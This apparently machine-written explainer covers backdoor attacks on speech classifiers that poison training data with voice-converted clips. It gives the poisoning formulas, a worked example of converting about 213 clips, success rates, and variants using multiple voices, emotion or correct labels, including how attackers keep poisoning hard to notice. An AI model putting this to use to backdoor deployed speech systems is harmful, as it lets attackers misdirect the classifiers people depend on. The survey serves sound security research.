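# Backdoor attacks on speech classifiers that poison training data with converted voices

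## Speech classifiers, backdoors and voice conversion

A speech classifier is a model that assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the commands "stop" and "go" or the names of known speakers. Developers train it on thousands of labelled clips, often collected by somebody else, and anyone who can alter those clips can influence what the model learns. An attacker can do this unobtrusively with voice conversion, which changes who seems to be speaking in a recording but keeps the words. The attacker converts a small share of the training clips into one chosen voice, the *trigger voice*, and gives them all the same label, the *target label*. A model trained on the altered data classifies ordinary speech as it should, but it assigns nearly any clip in the trigger voice to the target label. Security researchers call this hidden rule a *backdoor* and the property of the input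 that activates it a *trigger*.

### From a recording to a label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second of sound in a typical speech dataset. For most classifiers, software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, trained their classifiers on log-Mel spectrograms, which group the frequencies into bands spaced roughly according to human hearing and record the logarithm of the energy in each band. A further step, the discrete cosine transform, condenses each frame into a short list of numbers called Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022),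 in *Can You Hear It?*, computed these coefficients from 25-millisecond frames taken every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second clip became a grid just under a hundred frames long.

According to Koffas and colleagues, such processing is meant to discard what a command recogniser does not need, including noise and the timbre of the voice. Spectral features cannot discard all of it, because the log-Mel models of Cai and colleagues still learned triggers that consisted only of a change of voice. Some models, such as the speaker recognition network RawNet3, skip this step and work directly on the raw waveform.

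The network then computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the total error over the $N$ training clips as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a clip, $y_i$ its label, $F_{\theta}$ the network, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss function that measures how far the output is from the label. The formula does not distinguish between features that should determine the label, such as the spoken word, and features that should not, such as the voice. If every clip in a certain voice is labeled "stop", the network can lower its error by using the voice to predict the label.

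Research on these attacks concentrates on two tasks, keyword spotting and speaker recognition. Keyword spotting means recognising single spoken commands, and its standard benchmark is Google's Speech Commands dataset. The version that Cai and colleagues used holds 64,728 clips of about one second each, in which many people speak 30 English words. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides speaker recognition into identification, which assigns a recording to one of the enrolled speakers, and verification, which decides whether a recording matches a claimed identity. Only identification is classification in the strict sense. Identification and verification both use speaker embeddings, lists of numbers computed from speech that are similar for recordings of the same person. A good keyword-spotting model should ignore whose voice it hears, but a speaker identification model has to rely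 on the voice, so a trigger made of voice quality lies in the same information the model uses to identify the speaker.

### Backdoors and neighbouring attacks

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that recognized ordinary stop signs but misidentified those with a yellow Post-it note attached. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. To explain why this is possible, they imagine two networks, one that classifies the input and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that outputs the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. An attacker who can't add a second network can still make the first perform both functions by poisoning its training data.

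A careful customer tests a new model on held-out validation data and accepts it if it is accurate enough. This test does not reveal the backdoor because the validation data contain no trigger. Retraining did not fully remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues adapted the American sign classifier to Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced the adapted model's accuracy by 25% on average.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker decides in advance what the model's weakness will be and can pick a trigger that suits the occasion. Backdoors are easily confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models". To create one, the attacker has to find a weakness the model already has.

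A backdoor also differs from poisoning that makes a model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that routine performance metrics usually reveal it, since overall accuracy falls. Even a narrower attack can be easy to detect. Gu and colleagues cite one that poisoned 10% of the data in a collaborative training scheme and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, an error that any validation set would reveal.

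An attacker who poisons training data with converted voices also needs control over test data, because someone has to convert a clip and submit it when the model is in use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data, but not every audio trigger requires both. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used the sound of rain as a trigger, and rain can set off the backdoor with no attacker present.

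### The attacker's access, and how researchers score an attack

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker extensive control, including the ability to change the learning rate and set weights by hand. Studies of converted voices give the attacker less control. In *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can read and change training clips and their labels but cannot change the loss function, the model's architecture or the batch size (the number of clips that the network processes at a time). Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know these settings either. The literature calls such an attack *poison-only*. Once the victim has trained and deployed the model, the attacker must also be able to feed it a converted recording.

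The papers offer assumed scenarios, rather than reported incidents, for how an attacker would get such access. Ye and colleagues imagine an employee of a company that trains models for customers. This insider is slightly odd, because they can freely change the customer's data but have no control over the training run. Shared datasets fit this kind of access better. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for others to use it, while Koffas and colleagues and Xin and colleagues point to crowdsourced speech collections, to which a malicious contributor can upload clips.

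In *dirty-label* poisoning, the attacker alters a clip and changes its label to the target label, so a clip of someone saying "go" enters the training set as "stop". Anyone who listens to the clip and reads its label will notice the mismatch. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker alters only clips that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. NIST considers this the more realistic setting because the attacker often cannot control the labelling. It is also harder to make work. Cai and colleagues explain that a clip of "stop" labelled "stop" already contains everything the network needs to classify it correctly, so training on it does little to make the network learn the trigger. In Xin and colleagues' experiments with rain, poisoning 2% of the clips and changing their labels set off the backdoor in more than 90% of tests. With correct labels, a convolutional network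 needed about 5%, or 1,000 clips, to reach the same level, and a recurrent network needed more.

Three numbers recur in every paper on the subject.

- The *poisoning rate* is the share of training clips that the attacker has altered. If the attacker alters $n$ of $N$ clips, it is $n/N$.
- The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test clips that the model assigns to the target label. Papers often shorten it to "ASR", which also stands for automatic speech recognition.
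- *Benign accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test clips without a trigger. It means something only next to the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

As a baseline, Ye and colleagues adapted BadNets to sound by putting a fixed pattern into the lowest ten frequencies of the spectrogram, at a poisoning rate of 1%. A keyword model trained on clean data was 98.01% accurate. The poisoned model had an attack success rate of 99.98%, but its benign accuracy was still 97.26%, so a customer who saw only that figure would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

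Attack success rates need careful reading because papers do not all count the same clips. Koffas and colleagues computed theirs on the entire test set, including clips that already belong to the target class. With ten classes of equal size, a trigger that had no effect would therefore score about 10%. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by measuring success on recordings from speakers other than the target.

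### How voice conversion works

A voice converter takes two inputs, a source recording that supplies the words and a reference recording that supplies the voice. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *X-VC*, describe the usual design as analysis followed by synthesis. Analysis extracts a representation of the words from the source, with as little information as possible about the speaker. Synthesis combines this representation with information about the reference voice and reconstructs a waveform. Conversion mainly changes timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same words at the same pitch and loudness.

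One simple voice conversion method is kNN-VC, which Mandel and Chazan (2026) summarise and build on in *From A to B to A*. A pretrained speech model turns every short frame of the source and reference recordings into a list of numbers. The converter then replaces each source frame with the most similar material from the reference recording, and a vocoder, a network that turns such lists back into sound, produces the audio. The result has the same words as the source but is made entirely from the reference speaker's material.

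Newer systems learn to recombine voice and words instead of looking up the combination. The converter of Zheng and colleagues uses a speaker embedding to keep the identity consistent across the utterance, and frame-by-frame detail from the reference to reproduce the fine texture. Voice and words are fairly easy to separate. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suppresses timbre and keeps the phonetic content with only a linear transformation. The system in *TTSonic* (2026) was never trained to convert voices, but it does so when given speech tokens from one person and the speaker embedding of another.

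The separation of voice from words is imperfect. Some of the source speaker's timbre can remain in the output, which *Zero-VC* (2026) and other work on conversion call timbre leakage, and an analysis that removes too much of the speaker's voice damages the words. A converted clip is therefore an imitation of the trigger speaker's voice, with any traces left by the particular program that made it.

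Text-to-speech systems can also imitate a voice. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents one that copies timbre from one reference recording and speaking style from another. But text-to-speech has to generate a sentence's timing and melody from written words, while voice conversion starts from an existing recording and generally keeps its timing. This makes voice conversion convenient for poisoning a dataset, since each converted clip keeps the word and much of the delivery of the real training clip it was made from.

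Voice converters in 2026 are good, but their output still measures worse than real speech. *Understanding Hyperspherical Geometry of ECAPA-TDNN Embedding* (2026) compares several on speakers who were not in their training data. An automatic transcriber got 2.33% of words wrong in real recordings and 4.84% in the output of Seed-VC, a widely used converter. Similarity to the intended speaker, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for real speech, 0.69 for Seed-VC and 0.75 for another converter, EZ-VC. With only 40 utterances per condition, the error margins on the word error rates overlap.

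Voice conversion systems also need very little audio of the voice they imitate. Mandel and Chazan tested five systems with between 3 and 60 seconds of reference speech. The speaker similarity of their own system rose from 0.61 with 3 seconds to 0.71 with 10, and barely improved with more. The older kNN-VC had a word error rate of 43% with 3 seconds and 4% with 30, because a 3-second recording rarely contains a good match for every sound. An attacker with a current system therefore needs only one spoken sentence to define a trigger voice, and the system in *X-VC* can convert speech into that voice while the speaker is still talking.

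### Earlier audio triggers

Before anyone used converted voices, researchers added sounds to clips as triggers. The earliest were bursts of background noise, random signals and tones of a fixed frequency. These triggers worked, but Koffas and colleagues objected that people can hear them.

Koffas and colleagues used a 21-kilohertz pulse, which is above the range of human hearing, as the trigger. Their attack reached success rates of up to 100% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. They also set off the backdoor in a speech recognition app on an Android phone by playing the pulse from a laptop. However, a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a 21-kilohertz pulse needs more than 42,000 samples per second, and Koffas and colleagues had to upsample their dataset from 16,000 to 44,100. When Xin and colleagues tried an ultrasonic trigger on speech sampled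 at the usual 16,000, the attack success rate was 14.58% on one network and 2.45% on another. Even when a recording preserves the pulse, it shows up plainly in a spectrogram, as Cai and colleagues point out, and a simple filter removes it.

Other groups used sounds that people hear but ignore. Xin and colleagues used rain, whistles and bird calls as triggers, and achieved attack success rates above 96% on keyword models at a poisoning rate of 5%. They acknowledge that a common sound such as rain will set off the backdoor often, which makes the attack more damaging but also more likely to be discovered.

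JingleBack, from a group that again included Koffas, ran the speech through electric guitar effects instead of adding a sound, and used the resulting style as the trigger. This was an important change because the trigger was now a transformation of the whole clip, with no separate sound to cut out. However, *Evil Operation* (2023) criticises the method for altering the audio so heavily that listeners readily notice. In a small test by Cai and colleagues, nobody rated JingleBack's clips as natural, and nobody rated clips with ambient sounds as natural either. The test used the guitar style with the strongest attack, so a milder one might have been rated more natural.

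Researchers still needed a transformation that leaves speech sounding like speech. Later work has tried several, including changing the speaking speed, the emotional tone and the phase, which is the relative timing of a sound's component frequencies. In 2023, Ye and colleagues and another group, Cai and colleagues (including Koffas), chose to make the speech sound like a different speaker.

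## How a converted voice becomes a trigger

Two groups published the converted-voice attack within months of each other. *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to keyword spotting, while Ye and colleagues applied it to both keyword spotting and speaker recognition. The groups used different converters but poisoned the data in the same way.

### Building the poisoned dataset

The attacker picks a small random subset of the training clips, converts each one into the trigger voice, gives it the target label, and replaces the original with it. The victim then trains a model on the poisoned dataset with their usual settings.

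Ye and colleagues write the clean dataset as $D_c = \{(x_i, y_i),\ i = 1, \dots, N\}$ and the attacker's subset as $D_s$. The altered clips then form the set

$$D_p = \{(v(x,t),\, y_t) \mid (x,y) \in D_s\}$$

- $x$ is an original recording from the subset and $y$ is its correct label.
- $t$ is the reference recording that supplies the trigger voice.
- $v$ is the voice converter, so $v(x,t)$ is a recording with the words of $x$ in the voice of $t$.
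- $y_t$ is the target label, the same for every clip.

The correct label $y$ does not appear in the altered pair because the attacker discards it. The victim receives the dataset

$$D_b = (D_c - D_s) \cup D_p$$

The minus sign removes the original versions of the chosen clips, and the union adds the converted versions. The total is still $N$, so counting the clips would not reveal the poisoning.

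Training on $D_b$ uses the same formula as training on clean data, but the total error now has two parts:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c - D_s} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\theta}(x),\, y\right) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_s} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\theta}(v(x,t)),\, y_t\right)$$

The first sum is small if the network classifies ordinary speech correctly, and the second is small if it gives clips in the trigger voice the target label. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first sum has 99 times as many terms as the second, so one might expect the network to ignore the poisoned clips as noise.

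The network learns the poisoned clips anyway, partly because doing so hardly conflicts with learning the clean ones. Few or no ordinary clips are in the trigger voice, so the network can change its answer for that voice without making more mistakes elsewhere. Errors on the poisoned clips also add a lot to the training loss. For their command models, both groups used the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the training data. Suppose a clip of "go" has been converted to the trigger voice and labelled "stop", but the network gives "stop" a probability of only 0.1%. The loss on this clip is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. For a clean clip whose correct label gets 95%, the loss is about 0.05. The poisoned clip adds as much to the total loss as roughly 135 such clean clips, and the easiest way for the network to reduce that loss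 is to base its answer on the voice.

### What the converted clips have in common

A trigger such as a tone or a fixed spectrogram pattern is the same signal in every poisoned clip, so subtracting the clean version of a clip from the poisoned one always leaves the same remainder. Voice conversion leaves no constant remainder, because the converter synthesises the whole recording again. If one person says "go" and another says "right", the converted clips have different waveforms and spectrograms, and they share no segment that a defender could cut out. Ye and colleagues call this kind of trigger *sample-specific*, in contrast to *sample-agnostic* triggers, which are identical in all clips.

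The converted clips share the converter $v$ and the reference recording $t$, so each has approximately the timbre of one voice, regardless of who spoke or which word they said. To learn the backdoor, the network needs internal features that respond to this timbre, rather than a template to match. A network trained on spectrograms of many speakers can easily form such features. Xiong and colleagues explain their own trigger, a filter that alters the phase of speech, in the same way. Their poisoned recordings differ in content, but all have gone through the same transformation and have the same label, and the model learns to associate the transformation with the label.

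The attacker also chooses the clips at random, so that they include all the words and many speakers. The trigger voice, together with any traces of the converter, is then the only thing that consistently predicts the target label. If the attacker converted only recordings of "go", the network could reduce its error by learning a narrower rule, such as one for "go" in the trigger voice.

### A worked example

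The attacker needs to convert little data. In a 2022 experiment, Cai and colleagues took 23,682 one-second clips of ten commands from Google's Speech Commands dataset and used nine tenths of them, or about 21,314 clips, for training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker converts about 213 clips, which is three and a half minutes of audio in a training set of almost six hours.

Suppose the target label is "stop", all ten commands are equally common, and the attacker picks clips at random. About 21 of the 213 clips are already recordings of "stop" and keep their label. The attacker relabels the other 192. Each of the nine other commands loses about 21 of its 2,131 clips, or 1%, which is too few to affect how well the network recognises the command. The "stop" class grows to about 2,323 clips, 9% of which are in the trigger voice. Someone who listened only to clips labelled "stop" would therefore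 hear a converted one about once in every eleven clips, compared with once in every hundred across the whole dataset.

Poisoning rates from different papers are not always comparable. Cai and colleagues calculated their 2022 rates from all 23,682 clips, including the test clips, so the 150 poisoned clips they report as 0.63% are 0.70% of the training data. It is safer to compare the number of poisoned clips.

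### Results on spoken commands

For the conversion, Cai and colleagues used a system called StarGANv2-VC and took their trigger voices from VCTK, a collection of recordings by 109 English speakers. To plant a single backdoor, they picked one speaker at random and trained the converter on that person's recordings. (They also planted several backdoors at once, each with its own voice.)

Cai and colleagues attacked four networks. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the frames of a spectrogram in order and retains information from earlier ones. The other three, VGG16, ResNet18 and WideResNet-10-10, are convolutional networks developed for images, and they process the spectrogram as a picture. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and measured the attack's success only on test clips whose correct label was not the target label.

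The average attack success rate across the four networks was close to 97% with less than 1% of the data poisoned. The LSTM was the easiest to attack. The attack succeeded on it 92% of the time with only 50 converted clips, less than a minute of audio, and about 100% of the time with 150.

Cai and colleagues used the ultrasonic pulse of Koffas and colleagues, lasting 100 milliseconds, as a baseline. They reported that the converted voice outperformed the pulse on the LSTM by 72% with 50 poisoned clips and by 58.2% with 150. On ResNet18, it outperformed the pulse by 38.8% at a low poisoning rate. But on VGG16 and WideResNet-10-10, the pulse was the better trigger when few clips were poisoned.

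Cai and colleagues explain this pattern by how much of the clip each trigger occupies. A change of timbre lasts the whole recording, which suits an LSTM because it follows the sound over time. The pulse is a local detail, and they argue that ResNet18 loses many such details, while VGG16 and WideResNet-10-10 capture them better. The explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. Testing a pulse as long as the clip, for example, would have shown whether duration caused the pattern.

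Poisoning reduced benign accuracy slightly, and the loss grew with the number of poisoned clips. The LSTM was 92.75% accurate when trained on clean data, and its accuracy changed by 0.08 percentage points with 50 poisoned clips and by 0.78 with 500. The average change over all networks and numbers of poisoned clips was 0.45 points for the converted voice and 0.53 for the pulse.

In their 2023 paper, Cai and colleagues repeated the single-voice attack with "left" as the target label, a poisoning rate of 1%, and two newer networks, KWT and EAT, in place of VGG16 and WideResNet. On ten commands, the attack success rate ranged from 92.32% on EAT to 99.61% on the LSTM. On 30 commands, it ranged from 93.01% to 98.01%. They also tried five trigger voices on the ten-command set. For any one network, the success rate varied by at most 3.2 percentage points between voices, which was less than it varied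 between networks.

The 2023 comparison also included a trigger made of ambient sounds, which had an attack success rate above 99% on every network and both datasets. Converted voices are therefore not the most reliable trigger, but they have the advantage that listeners in the same study found them natural.

### Results on speaker recognition

Ye and colleagues used FreeVC, a pretrained voice converter. It needs no transcript and takes the voice from a single reference recording, so the attacker does not have to train a converter for the trigger speaker.

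They tested two command models, VGG19 and a WideResNet, on the Speech Commands dataset. For speaker recognition, they trained SincNet on TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences, and RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. They used 90% of each dataset for training, poisoned 1%, and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with their audio version of BadNets, the fixed pattern in the lowest ten frequencies of the spectrogram.

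| Model | Task | Accuracy after clean training | BadNets: benign accuracy | BadNets: attack success rate | Converted voice: benign accuracy | Converted voice: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | commands | 98.01% | 97.26% | 99.98% | 97.59% | 99.04% |
| WideResNet | commands | 98.14% | 97.34% | 99.99% | 97.88% | 99.39% |
| SincNet | speakers | 99.77% | 99.22% | 100% | 99.29% | 100% |
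| RawNet3 | speakers | 92.72% | 92.02% | 99.84% | 92.11% | 99.94% |

The converted voice lowered accuracy by 0.26 to 0.61 percentage points, and BadNets lowered it by 0.55 to 0.80. BadNets had a slightly higher attack success rate on the command models, but the two attacks were practically equal on the speaker models. Ye and colleagues report averages without showing how much the runs varied, so gaps of a tenth of a point, such as the one between the two attacks on RawNet3, are not reliable evidence of a difference. Both attacks succeed almost every time, so the argument for voice conversion again depends on how the clips sound.

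The converted voice worked somewhat better as a trigger in speaker recognition than in command recognition. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information the converter changes. A speaker model already relies on the voice, and the poisoned data only add a second voice to one person's class. Ye and colleagues say the resulting model treats the fake speaker and the target speaker as the same category.

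The attack's success on SincNet and RawNet3 is unlikely to have come even partly from a resemblance between the trigger voice and the target speaker. Such a resemblance could matter because voice conversion can deceive speaker recognition without any poisoning, if the attacker imitates an enrolled person's voice. But when Ye and colleagues ran the attack with three other target labels, the attack success rate on RawNet3 was at least 99.94% each time, and a single converted voice is unlikely to resemble every target speaker. On VGG19, where the labels are words, the rates were between 98.79% and 98.92%.

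The choice of reference recording also made little difference. With three other sentences by the same trigger speaker, the attack success rate was between 98.42% and 99.21% on VGG19 and between 99.12% and 99.98% on RawNet3. Ye and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. The attack success rate was high even at very low poisoning rates, rose as they poisoned more clips, and then levelled off.

### How far these results reach

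All of these models assign every input a label from a fixed list. A ten-command model has only ten possible outputs, one of which is the attacker's label. A real voice assistant must also recognise that most speech around it is not a command, but the ten-command models of Cai and colleagues have no label for such speech.

Backdoors may succeed less often when the model's output is open-ended. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in Whisper-medium, a transcription model, to make it output a fixed text in response to one chosen person's voice. A clip counted as a success only if the transcript matched that text exactly. The backdoor succeeded on 90.2% of clips with the voice of the actor Judi Dench, but the averages for four other voices were between 49.9% and 67.7%. The trigger was the person's natural, unconverted voice, so the lower rates may be due as much to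 the trigger as to the task. Still, success rates varied far more across these voices than across the five trigger voices that Cai and colleagues compared on command models.

The same converter produced the poisoned training clips and the triggered test clips, so the success rates measure how well a network recognises one program's imitation of a voice. They don't establish that another converter's imitation would work, and when Ye and colleagues tested RawNet3 on real recordings of the trigger speaker, the backdoor did not activate. An attacker may therefore need the same converter to poison the training data and to trigger the backdoor.

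The data are also cleaner than what a deployed system receives. In the main experiments, test clips come from the same public collection as the training clips and reach the network as files. An attacker targeting a device in someone's home would have to play the converted clip through a loudspeaker, and the room and the microphone would alter it. The experiments also assume an unusually trusting victim who trains on the dataset without checking it.

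### Replications

The two original groups used different converters and mostly different networks, and both reached attack success rates above 90% by poisoning about 1% of the data. Their agreement is the best evidence that the attack doesn't depend on one laboratory's set-up.

Later papers have used the 2022 attack by Cai and colleagues as a baseline for new attacks. *EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compared it with its own method, which changes the emotion in a voice. On four command models, the converted-voice attack had a success rate of 99.78% to 99.98% with 250 or 300 poisoned clips. The paper also extended the converted-voice attack to two speaker models, where its success rate was above 99.9% with 250 poisoned clips for ECAPA-TDNN and 300 for SincNet. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on four command models, two of them adapted from speaker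 verification, and reported success rates of 97.27% to 99.27% with 300 to 400 poisoned clips.

These two papers share authors, so they amount to one replication rather than two. Both report the number of poisoned clips at which each attack reached roughly its best result, so a high success rate is partly a product of the design. The number of clips is more informative, and it is of the same order as the 213 in the example above. On EAT, Cai and colleagues measured 92.32% in 2023, while Yao and colleagues measured 99.93% on a version of the same network with 300 clips. This difference remains unexplained, though it may be due to the two groups' different training settings.

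Two other recent papers report similar experiments, but neither replicates the voice-conversion attack. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, attacked emotion-recognition models by mixing a short snippet of synthetic speech into each clip, leaving the speaker's own voice in place. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, reproduced seven published audio backdoors with an average attack success rate of 98.56%, but they poisoned 20% of the training data, and none of the seven triggers converts one speaker's voice into another's.

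## Variants: several voices, emotion and unchanged labels

The basic attack converts whole clips into one voice and gives them all one label. Later variants plant several backdoors in one model, keep the labels correct, change the emotion of the speech instead of the speaker, or change only part of each clip. Most of these variants need more poisoned clips than the basic attack, or more control over training. Yao and colleagues claim that their emotional variant needs far fewer poisoned clips, but the evidence is weak.

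### Several voices, each with its own label

An attacker who plants three backdoors, each pairing a trigger voice with a different target label, can choose which of the three labels the model outputs by choosing which voice to convert a clip into. A single backdoor offers only one target label. The attacker poisons a separate random set of clips for each voice, so three backdoors at the same poisoning rate need three times as many poisoned clips as one.

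Backdoors in the same model can interfere with each other. If two trigger voices sound alike, and the attacker labels clips in one "stop" and clips in the other "go", the network is trained on almost the same timbre with two different labels, which makes both backdoors harder to learn. Even if it learns them, a clip in one voice may trigger the other voice's backdoor. When Cai and colleagues first tried three voices in 2022, the attack success rate was slightly lower than with one, and the interference was worse when they poisoned few clips.

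Their remedy was to pick voices that differ as much as possible. For each candidate speaker, they computed an x-vector, a common type of speaker embedding. The distance between speakers $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d(i,j) = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of speaker $i$. In the 2023 version, the selection starts with the two speakers who are farthest apart and keeps adding the remaining speaker who is farthest from those already chosen. None of this requires any knowledge of the victim's model.

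Cai and colleagues compared this selection with a random choice of three voices on the ten-command dataset. The table gives attack success rates for both, along with their single-voice results.

| Network | One voice | Three random voices | Three dissimilar voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.61% | 89.10% | 92.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.57% | 91.24% | 97.78% |
| KWT | 99.22% | 92.34% | 97.03% |
| EAT | 92.32% | 87.65% | 93.78% |

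Choosing dissimilar voices raised the attack's success rate by 3.7 to 6.5 percentage points. On ResNet-18 and EAT, three dissimilar voices worked about as well as one voice. But on the LSTM, choosing dissimilar voices recovered only about a third of the drop in success rate from using three voices instead of one, so similarity between voices can't fully explain that drop.

Random voices also reduced benign accuracy more. KWT was 91.35% accurate after clean training, 90.13% with three dissimilar voices and 88.54% with three random ones. The drop with random voices, almost three points, is much larger than the basic attack causes, and a developer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice it.

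All three triggers in the multi-backdoor experiment were voices. Later descriptions by Yao and colleagues and in *SPBA* (2025), which presents an attack that uses a speech language model, are slightly wrong in saying that this work combined pitch and timbre triggers to attack several targets.

### Moving every class to the next

An attacker can also use a single voice to change every class into a different one. In this *all-to-all* setting, the attacker numbers the $K$ classes from 0 to $K-1$ and gives each converted clip the label

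$$y' = (y + 1) \bmod K$$

where $y$ is the correct label and "mod $K$" sends the last class back to the first. If "go" comes after "stop" in the numbering, a converted "stop" gets the label "go".

The all-to-all backdoor is harder to learn than the basic one. When all converted clips have the same label, the network can respond to the voice alone. In the all-to-all setting, it has to recognise the word in the trigger voice and then output the label of a different word. It also has to learn ten rules from the poisoned clips instead of one. In the worked example above, a poisoning rate of 1% meant 213 clips, which would leave only about 21 for each rule.

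Cai and colleagues therefore raised the poisoning rate to 15%, which would be about 3,200 clips in that example. They tested ResNet-18 on ten commands, and the attack success rate averaged 90.6% across the classes. It was highest for "left", at 95.13%, and lowest for "go" and "no", at just over 81%, possibly because these two words rhyme. If the network mistakes a converted "go" for "no", it gives the label that follows "no", and the attack fails.

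Benign accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on average, and by more than four points on "go". All-to-all poisoning requires the attacker to alter fifteen times as many clips, succeeds less often and reduces accuracy more noticeably.

### Keeping the labels correct

Cai and colleagues also tried a clean-label version of the attack. If the target label is "left", the attacker converts only recordings of "left" into the trigger voice and doesn't change their labels. Once the model is in use, the attacker converts a recording of another word and relies on the trigger voice to make the model classify it as "left".

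Correct labels weaken the link between the voice and the target label, and the cross-entropy loss shows by how much. Let $z_t$ be the score that the network computes for a clip's label and $p_t$ the probability that it gives to that label. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

and its size determines how strongly the clip pushes the network to raise that score. For a dirty-label clip to which the network gives a probability of 0.1%, the size is 0.999. For a clean-label clip to which it gives 95%, because it recognises the word, the size is 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The push shrinks further as the network gets better at recognising the word, and part of it goes into strengthening the link between the word and the label, which the attacker doesn't need.

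Clean-label training data also contain no clip in which the voice indicates one label and the word another. The attacker later submits such a clip, for example a recording of "go" in the trigger voice. The network has not been trained to choose the label by voice when the two conflict, and it has been trained on thousands of clips in which the word determines the label.

With 9% of the data poisoned, the clean-label attack succeeded 73% of the time on average across the four networks. With changed labels, the average was 97% with only 1% of the data poisoned. Cai and colleagues ran the same test with another of their triggers, which raises the pitch of a clip and hides a short high-pitched signal in its loudest part. That trigger reached 81% with correct labels but was the weaker of the two with changed labels, a reversal they don't explain.

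Cai and colleagues also don't say whether the 9% is a share of all training clips, as the poisoning rate is elsewhere in the paper, or a share of the target class. With ten classes of equal size, the target class makes up only 10% of the data, so poisoning 9% of all clips would mean converting nine out of ten recordings of "left". A person who listened to a few of them would hear the same voice almost every time. If the figure means 9% of the target class, the attacker converts only about 190 clips, and the attack is far more practical.

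A correct label is also harder to define for speaker recognition. After voice conversion, "left" is still the correct label for a recording of that word, but the original speaker's name no longer matches the voice a listener hears. A clean-label attack on a speaker model would need a trigger that preserves the speaker's identity, such as a change of emotion.

### Changing the emotion

Emotional voice conversion alters features such as rhythm and intonation to make a speaker sound, for example, angry or happy, while keeping the words and the speaker the same. Yao and colleagues used it as the trigger in *EmoAttack*. They ran an emotion recognition model over the clean clips, most of which it classified as neutral, then converted some of the neutral clips to another emotion and gave them the target label. Choosing source clips regardless of their emotion could make the attack weaker or less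 stable. Anger and happiness worked with fewer clips than sadness or surprise.

With 50 to 60 poisoned clips, the attack success rate was at least 99.92% on four command models and two speaker models. In the same experiments, timbre conversion needed 250 to 300 clips to reach similar rates. The two attacks had almost the same effect on benign accuracy, so the claimed advantage is only that the first attack needs fewer clips.

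That comparison is weak evidence, because Yao and colleagues ran the rival attack themselves. Researchers tune their own method carefully and have less reason to get the best out of a baseline. The published results for timbre conversion are better than this rerun suggests:

- On an LSTM, Cai and colleagues needed only 150 clips for a success rate of about 100%. Yao and colleagues list 250 for a related network, an LSTM with attention.
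- On SincNet, Ye and colleagues reported 100% after poisoning 1% of the training data from TIMIT. The full corpus has only 6,300 recordings, so this was at most about 57 clips. Yao and colleagues list 300 for SincNet.

These figures suggest that emotional conversion needs perhaps a third as many clips as timbre conversion, or just as many, rather than a fifth. But they don't settle the matter either, because the networks, converters and training settings differ. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), co-written by Yao, could have provided a second measurement, but its comparison omits *EmoAttack*.

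The trigger in *EmoAttack* may also not be the emotion itself. When Yao and colleagues converted neutral clips to other emotions, an emotion recognition model identified the intended emotion in only about 74% of cases, yet the backdoor worked on more than 99.9% of converted clips. The recogniser's mistakes must explain some of the gap, but the attacked models may have learned traces of the converter that are more consistent than the emotion.

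Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, avoided this problem by using datasets of real emotional speech instead of converted voices. They attacked models that identify speakers. The attacker picks a trigger emotion, such as sadness, and a target speaker. The attacker then deletes the target speaker's own sad recordings, so that the model is never trained on the correct association, and relabels other people's sad recordings with the target speaker's name. A person can then set off the backdoor just by sounding sad, without any software when the model is in use. The natural voices in *You Are the Trigger* similarly need no software, and that attack also worked with several different speakers.

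The attack uses up far more data than *EmoAttack*. Schoof and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of each dataset, deleting recordings with the trigger emotion until the rest made up that share. The English part of their main dataset has 17,500 recordings, divided equally among five emotions. For a rate of 10%, about 1,560 of the 3,500 sad recordings would stay, all labelled with the wrong name, and the others would be deleted. Voice conversion doesn't change the size of the dataset, but after this attack, counting the recordings for each emotion could reveal that some are missing.

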